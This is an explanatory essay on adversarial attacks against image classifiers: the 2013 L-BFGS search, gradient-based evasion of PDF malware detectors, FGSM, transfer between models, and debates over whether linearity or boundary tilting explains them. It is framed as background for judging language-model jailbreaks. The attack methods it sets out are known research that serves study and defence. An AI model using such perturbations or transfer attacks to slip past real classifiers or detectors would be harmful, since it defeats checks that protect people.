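# Simple Attacks on Image Classifiers and What They Suggest for Judging Language-Model Jailbreaks

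## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the puzzle of 2013

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list, such as "ostrich" or "7". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels people have given to a large collection of pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, or in a way a person would ignore, so that a model gets it wrong.

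Researchers began to notice adversarial examples for deep networks (networks with many layers of such steps) in 2013, and three very simple ways of making them drew wide attention between 2014 and 2019. Language models now have a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are as simple as the earlier attacks on images. It is not obvious when such a simple trick counts as a research finding, but the history of the image attacks is long enough to help us judge.

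### From pixels to confidence

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey image of four pixels might have brightness values of 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose a classifier has to label this image A or B. The simplest design multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, once per class. With weights of −1, 2, 1 and 0 for A and 1, 0, 1 and 1 for B, the scores are 1.9 and 1.1. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. This gives 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B, so the label is A, with a confidence of 0.69. The leading image-classification networks do far more computation before this point, but they also end in a list of probabilities that add up to 1, as *Adversarial Machine Learning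 in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) explains.

The loss measures how wrong the model is on an input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If A is correct, the loss is 0.37. If the model had given A a probability of only 0.1, the loss would be 2.3. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. Training uses a gradient with respect to the weights instead, but an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, which for this image is 0.62, −0.62, 0 and 0.31. Brightening the first pixel raises the loss, brightening the second lowers it, and brightening the third makes no difference because both classes weight it equally.

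Now brighten the first pixel by 0.2, darken the second by 0.2 and brighten the fourth by 0.1. The scores become 1.3 and 1.4, and the label flips to B. The added change is the perturbation, and there are four common ways of stating its size, all known as norms:

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.5 |
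| L2 | straight-line length (square root of the summed squares) | 0.3 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.2 |

A norm bound is a limit on one of these numbers. Researchers use these numbers as rough stand-ins for visibility because, as Machado and colleagues note, it is hard to define a real measure of what human vision can pick up. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a change in one corner pixel has the same L-infinity size as the same change across the whole picture.

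Three image datasets recur in this research. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image is grey and measures 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs, also in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. ImageNet, in its usual competition form, has more than 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

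Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can therefore compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be confidence scores or, in the harder case, only labels. An attacker without access to the internals can also make adversarial examples on a different model and try them on the target. If an example succeeds, it is said to transfer.

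### An expensive search for invisible changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the best-known discovery of adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), they were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned rather than to break them. They looked for the smallest change that would move a picture into another class and expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

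Their procedure starts from a picture x and a wrong label chosen in advance. It looks for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network gives x + r the wrong label, while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a typical network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum instead:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

The loss here is measured against the wrong label, so lowering it pushes the network towards that label. The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is too high, the picture barely changes and keeps its original label, while a value that is too low changes the label but distorts the picture more than necessary. The search therefore has to try several values of c and solve the whole problem again for each. The solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard routine that uses successive gradients to estimate how a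 function curves (the "box" is the permitted range of pixel values). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same trade-off with the squared L2 distance in place of |r|.

Tabacof and Valle (2015) rebuilt the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. They allowed the solver up to 150 iterations for each value of the constant, and a single picture needed several values, so the computation added up quickly.

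The attack worked on every picture and every network that Szegedy and colleagues tried. They made AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, label photographs it had previously recognised correctly as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. On MNIST, an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong left the digits barely readable, yet about half of them were still labelled correctly.

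Transfer was the result that surprised Szegedy and colleagues most. They split the MNIST training pictures into two halves of 30,000. They trained network A on one half, network B on the same half but with different layer sizes, and network C on the other half with A's layer sizes. They then made adversarial examples for A and fed them to all three networks.

| Input | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
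|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest changes that fool A (size about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Transfer at the smallest size was modest, and against C it was only a few points above the effect of noise. The enlarged changes are stronger evidence of transfer. An attack computed on one network caused errors nearly half the time in another network trained on entirely different pictures, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. Some other figures in the paper deserve less weight. One linear model misclassified about 21% to 25% of the examples made for the multi-layer models, but it also misclassified 21.2% of its own unaltered training pictures.

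### The same discovery from the security side

A second group developed gradient-based attacks independently in the same year. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017; posted online that year, but the work is from 2013) studied an attacker who wants a malicious file to pass a detector. Their method follows the gradient to lower the detector's "malicious" score as far as it can within a fixed limit on the total change, rather than looking for the smallest change that works. They reasoned that an attacker would use the full amount of change allowed to get the file misclassified with high confidence, because a file that barely passes could be caught after a slight shift in the detector's threshold.

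As an illustration, they made a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a single flat boundary, mistake an MNIST "3" for a "7". The changes to the 784 pixels could total at most 5,000 grey levels (an L1 limit). Their main experiment used PDF files, which the detectors classified by counting keywords. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to fool the linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector could train a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real one and attack the substitute instead, which succeeded only slightly less often.

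Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because the gradient was close to zero over large regions, so the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards typical harmless ones, the search made progress again.

### Pockets, and what they left unexplained

It seems contradictory that a network can do well on new pictures but fail on near-copies of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the failures might lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but so finely spread that one lies next to virtually every test picture. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, but a real number picked at random has probability zero of being rational.

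Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison into a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, correctly if they are irrational and wrongly if they are rational. It is never wrong on randomly drawn test numbers, yet every one of them has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. This example resolves the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why a trained network would end up with a rule anything like this.

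The comparison also cannot be literally true. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixels, so any input that it gets wrong by a clear margin sits inside a small ball, with nonzero volume, of inputs that it also gets wrong. Tabacof and Valle measured roughly how large such regions are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise at many strengths, and checked whether the wrong label survived. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation to leave the wrong region completely, so the adversarial images were not isolated points, although the regions around the original pictures were even more stable.

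The idea that there are a great many such regions has held up better. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) found single perturbations that could be added to about 160 different pictures and move each one to its own arbitrarily chosen class. If the regions around different pictures carry unrelated labels and there are 1,000 classes, a random perturbation has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting the right class for one picture, and a one in 1,000ⁿ chance for n pictures. Such perturbations should therefore exist only if each picture has around 1,000ⁿ regions near it. For a hundred pictures, that number has about 300 digits. The model behind this estimate is deliberately crude, and the perturbations were larger than researchers usually allow, but the result suggests that the space is very finely divided.

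The common guess was that training divides the space like that because deep networks are non-linear. A network's output bends many times as the input changes, perhaps so sharply that pockets form. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy called this explanation speculative in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The nearest thing to evidence in the 2013 paper is a bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a small change. Multiplied together, the bounds allow the change to grow nearly 800,000 times. But these are upper limits, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, and that the analysis does not explain transfer. The statistician Cosma Shalizi was also unpersuaded, in 2014 slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*.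 The bound describes the network over its whole input space, while the puzzle concerns what happens close to particular pictures.

Two of the 2013 results fit the pocket story badly. One is that Szegedy and colleagues had also fooled linear classifiers, the simple weigh-and-add design of the four-pixel example, and the least constrained of these needed about the same distortion as the multi-layer networks (0.062, against 0.058 and 0.065). A linear classifier with ten classes cuts the input space into at most ten flat-sided regions. It has no pockets. (Shalizi's slides propose that someone try the attack on a support vector machine, which Biggio and colleagues had already done.)

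The other is transfer. If pockets were accidents of one training run, a network with different weights and training pictures should have its pockets elsewhere. Tabacof and Valle suggested that wide adversarial regions help explain transfer, because a boundary can shift a little and still leave the same picture on the wrong side. That seems right but incomplete, because it assumes that two separately trained networks put their boundaries in nearly the same places, which is most of what needed explaining.

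Shalizi's reading group offered two other explanations, without a test for either. One member, David Choi, wondered whether the effect was common to all spaces with very many dimensions, where most of a region's volume lies close to its surface and so most points are near some boundary. Shalizi speculated that even ten million training pictures leave big gaps around each picture, and that nothing in training rewards sensible behaviour inside those gaps. On that view, the network was doing what its designers had trained it to do.

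### What it would take to change understanding

Researchers had shown before 2013 that classifiers can fail under attack. Biggio and Roli trace this work back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper was nonetheless influential. In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award, crediting it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences. Yet Machado and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was still no fully accepted explanation of adversarial images.

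Besides showing one more failure, an attack might change understanding in three ways. It might lead to a testable explanation of which models will fail and why they fail together. It might provide a new method. Szegedy and colleagues had already improved a small network by mixing adversarial examples into its training, but according to Goodfellow and colleagues, finding those examples took too much computation for this to be practical, so a faster attack could make new experiments possible. Or it might change the view of what robustness has to cover. The 2013 work measured closeness by adding up pixel differences, and a model could withstand every change that was small by that measure and still fail on a picture that any person would call the same. Three simple attacks followed: one step along the sign of the gradient (the fast gradient sign method), a change to a single pixel, and a small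 rotation or shift. Each plainly added a failure to the list, but it is an open question which of the three other contributions, if any, each attack also made.

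## The fast gradient sign method

In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail on adversarial examples because they are too linear, not too nonlinear as was usually guessed. They argued that any model that adds up a very large number of inputs will fail in the same way. They used this explanation to derive the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that computes one gradient and takes one step.

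### A weighted sum with many terms

Most digital images store each colour value in 8 bits, so they drop any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier should therefore give the same answer for two images if every colour value differs by less than that. A limit on the largest change to any single value is called an L-infinity bound, usually written ε (epsilon).

Take a linear classifier whose score for some class is w·x, which means each input value times its weight, all added up. If an attacker adds a perturbation η (eta), the score becomes

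w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker wants w·η to be as large as possible while no single change exceeds ε. Each input contributes its own term to this sum, and the terms do not affect one another, so the attacker can choose each change separately. Where the weight is positive, the best choice is to raise the input by ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is to lower the input by ε. Either way the term comes to ε times the size of the weight, and no permitted change does better. The best perturbation is therefore

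η = ε · sign(w)

where sign(w) is a list of +1s and −1s (and a 0 wherever a weight is zero). With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by

ε · m · n

The limit ε does not depend on the number of inputs, but the rise grows with that number. A faint pattern that matches the weights can outweigh much stronger patterns that do not. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary picture.

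Andrej Karpathy's 2015 blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives a small example with ten inputs between −4 and 5, each with a weight of 1 or −1. The score is −3, which gives the class a probability of about 5%. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 0.5 to the score ten times, raising it to 2 and the probability to 88%. A change of 0.5 is not tiny for inputs of this size, but when there are more inputs, a much smaller change to each is enough.

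A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.007. Changing one value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign adds 0.00007 to the class's score, and changing all of them this way adds about 10.5. If the other classes' scores stay the same, this multiplies the odds in favour of the class by more than 30,000.

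Now suppose the attacker picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The sum of n random steps of equal size is typically about √n times one step. Here √n is 388, so the score moves up or down by about 0.027, and the odds change by about 3%. The two perturbations are the same size by every norm in the previous section, but the aligned one moves the score 388 times as far.

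| | Aligned signs | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each value | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Formula for the change in score | ε · m · n | about ε · m · √n |
| Change in score | 10.5 | about 0.027 |

This ratio holds quite generally. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier, a perturbation in a random direction must typically be about √n times as long as the shortest one that changes the label. They extended the result to non-linear classifiers with slightly curved boundaries, and their measurements on deep networks matched it closely. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the same scaling for random noise within an L-infinity limit, provided the linear classifier's weights are also random. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so √n is 28, which fits the 2013 finding that noise about sixteen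 times as strong as the adversarial change still left half of the digits correctly labelled.

The worked example assumes that the weights stay at 0.01 however many inputs there are. If they shrank as pictures grew, the rise in the score would grow more slowly or not at all. The attack's advantage over random noise does not depend on this assumption. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a toy task in which the distance to the boundary is 0.1 for pictures of any size. The random noise that the classifier can tolerate still grows with the number of pixels, and at 2,500 pixels it is at least 15 times the adversarial distance.

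### From a weighted sum to a network

A network's loss is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but for small enough changes it behaves roughly like one:

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + η · gradient

The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the same argument as before gives the attack:

η = ε · sign(gradient)

The four-pixel classifier in the previous section had a gradient of 0.62, −0.62, 0 and 0.31 for a picture of class A. With ε at 0.2, an attacker brightens the first and fourth pixels by 0.2, darkens the second by 0.2 and leaves the third alone. The scores become 1.3 for A and 1.5 for B, so the label flips to B. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.31, but it rises by 0.43. The approximation underestimates the rise by more than a quarter even for this simple model, because softmax and the logarithm are curved, but it still gives the right direction for every pixel.

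The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. The loss depends only on one weighted sum, so the change that pushes the sum furthest in the wrong direction also raises the loss the most. For a deep network, the method may not find the most harmful change, because it relies on the gradient at the original picture, which may not describe the loss some distance away.

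Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that networks are nearly linear because of how engineers design them. The popular ReLU unit passes a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so it is linear except for one bend. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, each of them linear. The older sigmoid unit follows an S-shaped curve, but engineers tune it to stay mostly in the middle, where the curve is nearly straight. They prefer these designs because training depends on gradients and works best when the gradients behave predictably. On this view, the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to attack.

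### What one step did

In the best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then added a perturbation with ε at 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, measured on the scale GoogLeNet converts pixel values to. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

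A single photograph proves little, so the results on whole test sets matter more:

| Model | Test pictures | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% (1.6% without attack) | – |
| Shallow softmax (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

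The changes to MNIST are visible. An ε of 0.25 shifts pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white, which is on average about four times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed in 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier ought to cope with changes of this size because an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. That is reasonable, but these examples fall under the part of the definition that covers changes a person would ignore, whereas the change to the panda is one a person cannot see. The CIFAR-10 figure is also hard to compare with the others, because its ε applies to preprocessed pictures whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5.

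The large ε alone does not explain the errors. In the 2013 experiments, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise of strength 0.3, slightly more than 0.25, to MNIST digits, and their two small multi-layer networks misclassified only about 5% of them. These were different networks, but the gap between 5% and 89.4% is too wide for that difference to explain much of it.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that a related method, rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient, also reliably produced adversarial examples. The rotation is applied to the list of pixel values, viewed as an arrow in a space with one dimension per pixel, and does not turn the picture itself.

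### A weaker attack and better evidence

FGSM is in most respects a worse attack than the 2013 search, which succeeded on every picture with a wrong label chosen in advance. An attacker can aim FGSM at a chosen label by stepping to lower the loss for that label, but this rarely works on a large network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner picked wrong labels at random and searched for the smallest ε that would succeed on each picture. The attack failed at every ε on 58% of MNIST pictures and 98% of ImageNet pictures.

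When any wrong label would do, however, one step succeeded on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Carlini and Wagner tested. The average ε was 0.004, no larger than their own far slower attack needed, but that result depends on searching for the right ε for each photograph. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes a later experiment that used a single ε for all photographs. The error on ImageNet was about 63% to 69% for values of ε from 2 to 32 brightness steps. If networks were simply linear, a step sixteen times as long should have raised the error much more.

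*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2013 search as having a high success rate but needing a lot of computation, and FGSM as having a low success rate but needing little. Needing so little computation made adversarial training practical. The chapter gives another reason for introducing FGSM, which was to test whether a linear approximation of the model is enough to find adversarial examples.

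Researchers learned more from FGSM, the weaker attack, than from the 2013 search. The search could follow the loss around any number of bends, so it would have found adversarial examples whether they lay in tiny scattered pockets or in broad regions. Its success could not show which was true. FGSM measures the slope of the loss once, at the original picture, and then moves in a straight line. If the loss bent sharply within that distance, the slope at the start would be a poor guide to the loss at the end, and the attack should usually have failed. Its success is therefore evidence that the loss does not bend sharply over that distance.

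The success of one long step shows that wrong answers lie in a direction that the gradient can find. It does not show that linearity causes those errors, since something else could also produce broad regions of error. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the success as evidence for their linear interpretation and also checked several of its other consequences. Goodfellow was more definite in a later KDnuggets article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, which calls it a "myth" that extreme non-linearity causes adversarial examples.

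### Why different models make the same mistake

The pocket explanation accounted for transfer less well than for the other 2013 results. If the linear explanation is right, an attacker needs only a large enough step in a direction roughly aligned with the gradient. Many perturbations will then work on any one model, and the same perturbation will work on two models if their gradients are similar.

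Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the gradients are similar because networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier's weights change little from one sample of training pictures to another, because learning algorithms generalise. This would explain why changes made for network A in 2013 also fooled network C, which was trained on entirely different pictures.

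Models should therefore agree on which wrong label to give, and not just fail on the same pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores a picture by how close it is to a stored template.

| Share of cases in which the model gave the same wrong label as the maxout network | Softmax | RBF |
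|---|---|---|
| All pictures that the maxout network got wrong | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only pictures that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Goodfellow and colleagues cautioned that the first row mostly reflects how often each model made mistakes, since a model that labels a picture correctly cannot share the maxout network's error. In the second row, which is the fairer test, the linear model agreed with the maxout network much more often than the RBF network did, as they had predicted.

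The RBF network's 54.3% agreement is still high for a model meant to be the non-linear contrast. Two models that picked evenly and independently among the nine wrong labels for each digit would agree about 11% of the time. The RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier in 53.6% of cases, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that its behaviour has a strong linear component. Alternatively, some digits may be easy for any classifier to confuse, so that an altered 4 tends to be labelled a 9 whatever the model. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all of the mistakes that models share, but said that a significant proportion were consistent with it.

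If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, they should be much less effective against an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST from different random starting points. Examples aimed at the whole ensemble, with ε at 0.25, produced an error rate of 91.1%. Examples aimed at just one network still produced an error rate of 87.9% in the ensemble. An attacker who knew one network therefore did almost as well as one who knew all twelve, which indicates that the weakness does not depend on random details of training. The twelve networks had the same design, however, so the result does not show that very different models share the weakness.

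Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether a model would be safer if it learned what real digits look like, instead of only learning to tell them apart. They chose a generative model (one trained to represent the data itself) that misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST test digits. FGSM raised its error rate to 97.5%. This showed that being generative is not enough to protect a model, although they noted that one such model cannot rule out the idea altogether.

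### Confidence far from the data

A linear model's score keeps rising as the input moves further in the right direction, so the model can become more confident as a picture becomes less like anything in its training data. An RBF unit's output, by contrast, is highest when the input matches its template and falls towards zero as the input moves away in any direction. If linearity causes confident mistakes, an RBF network should not make them.

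Under FGSM with ε at 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Its confidence can be this low because each class has its own unit, and the outputs need not add up to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples because of this low confidence, though the term overstates the robustness of a model that was wrong more than half the time. Still, a system that can reject low-confidence answers could catch these errors, but not those of a maxout network that was 97.6% confident in its mistakes.

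The same contrast appeared without any attack. Goodfellow and colleagues gave several MNIST models 10,000 pictures of random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above one half. The RBF network made no errors. A linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8% of the pictures, and a maxout network on 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The RBF network's result matches the explanation, but the order of the other two fits it less well, because the deep maxout network did much worse than the truly linear softmax classifier.

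RBF networks did not become a practical defence. They respond to how close an input is to a template, so they cope badly with ordinary variation in how a digit looks. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but every model non-linear enough to resist the attack fit its training data poorly. In 2018 Kurakin and colleagues still knew of nobody who had successfully trained a deep RBF network. These failures fit the proposed trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack, but they are only weak evidence that deep RBF networks cannot be trained.

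### Along a single line

In the most direct check, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST picture of a 4 forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction, continuing past the adversarial picture. They plotted how a maxout network with no special training changed its ten class scores, before softmax, as ε changed.

As ε varied, the scores followed nearly straight lines with occasional bends. The network gave the correct label only in a narrow band around the original picture, and outside that band the wrong labels were stable over wide ranges of ε. If adversarial examples lay in fine pockets, the label should have switched repeatedly between right and wrong. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered more than the exact point, which also helps to explain why a perturbation made for one picture often works on another.

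This plot shows one picture and one network. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner later ran a broader check, using their own stronger attack on the first 1,000 test pictures of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along the straight line from each original to its adversarial version, the target class's score changed nearly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The score can still have many small bends at that correlation, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

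## Whether linearity explains adversarial examples

The linear explanation of 2014 contains two claims: that linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, and that this behaviour is the main reason trained deep networks have them. A single counterexample can refute the first claim as a general rule, but the second depends on what trained networks are like. In later work, exact measurements on trained networks appear to refute the explanation, while proofs about random networks appear to confirm it.

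### Whether more pixels make the problem worse

In the 2014 argument, the attacker's total effect on a score, ε · m · n, grows with the number of inputs n. Tanay and Griffin objected that the ordinary score w·x is also a sum of n terms, so it grows with n too if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as pictures get larger. Adding 10 to a score matters much more if the score was 5 than if it was 500, so the attack's success depends on the ratio of the attacker's effect to the ordinary score, which stays constant as n grows.

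They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, interpolating between neighbours to fill in the new pixels, and added a little random noise to every pixel of both versions. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at either size. The L2 perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits was 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. But if every pixel changes by the same amount, L2 length grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Dividing by that square root (28 for the small digits, 200 for the large ones) gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was about as visible on the large digits even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

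This test is weaker than it looks, because interpolation adds hardly any independent dimensions. If Tanay and Griffin had copied each pixel, with its weight, 51 times, every term in w·x and in w·η would appear 51 times, and the ratio between the two sums would not change. The added noise does vary independently from pixel to pixel, but it carries no information about the digit, so a classifier gains nothing by using it. The experiment shows that the pixel count alone is not the cause, but it does not show what happens when the extra inputs vary independently.

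If a linear classifier's boundary passes through zero, the distance from a picture x to the boundary is the size of w·x divided by the length of w. As a fraction of the picture's own length, this distance is the cosine of the angle between x and w, ignoring its sign. When the new pixels copy old ones, the cosine stays the same. When pixel values vary independently of the weights, the terms of w·x largely cancel, as they do for random noise, so the attack's effect grows relative to the score by a factor of √n. Dimension therefore matters only to the extent that pictures are poorly aligned with the weights. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other without being copies, so real images fall somewhere between the two cases.

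### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each 100-by-100-pixel picture, the left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 pictures of each class. Its weights were near zero across the left half and nearly equal across the right half. If an attacker starts with a picture from the black class and follows the gradient, the right half turns grey at the boundary and white further on, by which point a person would agree that the picture had changed class.

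The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so it is a counterexample to the claim that "linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples", if Goodfellow and colleagues meant that as a universal rule. They also make a weaker claim, that a simple linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, which the half-noise task does not contradict. However, the task does show that the 2014 argument does not predict which classification tasks will be vulnerable.

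Tanay and Griffin also objected to the evidence from linear models. The perturbation that fooled logistic regression on 3s and 7s was easy to see, and they thought it looked much like the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon was invisible in the image and looked like noise on its own. A simple model can be expected to make mistakes when someone adds a visible trace of the wrong digit, and those mistakes do little to explain why a far better model fails on changes nobody can see.

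### A boundary tilted towards the data

Their own account starts from the fact that real pictures occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pictures and hardly vary in many directions. A boundary can separate the classes correctly within this thin region and still run very close alongside it.

Suppose each picture consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the second is always 0. A classifier that uses only the first number gets everything right, and an attacker must change a picture by 1 to reach the boundary. Tilting the boundary by 81 degrees makes the score 0.16 times the first number plus 0.99 times the second. Every real picture keeps its label because its second number is 0, but the boundary is now only 0.16 away, and the smallest change that reaches it is almost entirely in the second number. With thousands of dimensions, random noise would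 rarely point in that direction, so the classifier would look robust to noise.

Tilting the boundary changes few labels even if real pictures vary slightly in the second direction. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, where the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

To measure tilt in general, they reflected the average picture of one class in the boundary, as if in a mirror. If the reflection lands on the average of the other class, an attack of that size produces something like a genuine member of the other class. If it lands close to where it started, a tiny change is enough to fool the classifier. They defined the strength of the adversarial examples as

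strength = arctan(distance from the reflection to the other average / distance from the reflection to its own average)

When the boundary passes midway between the two averages, this equals the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the averages. Adversarial examples are weakest at 0 degrees and strongest near 90.

Tanay and Griffin then investigated why training tilts a boundary. They replaced 5% of the pictures in the half-noise task with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. They also varied the regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages a classifier from fitting every training picture exactly.

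| Task | Training | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Half-noise, 5% corrupted | regularised | 3° |
| Half-noise, 5% corrupted | not regularised | 87° |
| MNIST 3s and 7s | strongest regularisation tried | 4° |
| MNIST 3s and 7s | weakest regularisation tried | 83° |
| MNIST 3s and 7s | each pixel rescaled to equal variance first | 86° |
| MNIST 3s and 7s | whitened first (rescaled along combinations of pixels) | 90° |

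Without regularisation, the classifier for the half-noise task fitted all the corrupted pictures by using faint accidental patterns in them. The changes that fooled it were barely visible and looked like noise, as did the change to the panda picture. Tanay and Griffin took this as a sign that overfitting also causes adversarial examples in deep networks.

The last two rows of the table don't fit that conclusion well. Both classifiers made fewer test errors than the ones trained on raw pixels (1.2% and 1.5%), yet they had the steepest tilt. The whitened case is partly a numerical accident, but the rescaled one suggests that a boundary can tilt steeply without losing accuracy on new pictures. This supports tilting as a description but weakens the case that overfitting causes it. The unregularised half-noise classifier also supports part of the 2014 explanation, because it is perfectly linear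 and has nearly invisible adversarial examples.

### Counting the bends in trained networks

None of these experiments involved a deep network, but Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur tested the explanation directly on deep networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network of ReLU units is exactly linear except where a unit switches on or off, and one can compute every switching point along a straight line between two pictures. If a first-layer unit's input goes from 2 at one end to −3 at the other, the unit switches off two-fifths of the way along. Repeating this for each later layer, within each piece the earlier layers created, divides the line into stretches where the whole network is exactly linear.

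Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to the line between a test picture and a version that FGSM had altered successfully. The line crossed many pieces, whereas both pictures would lie in the same piece if the network were linear in that neighbourhood. It also tended to cross more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The difference is modest, and for about a quarter of the pictures the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random one.

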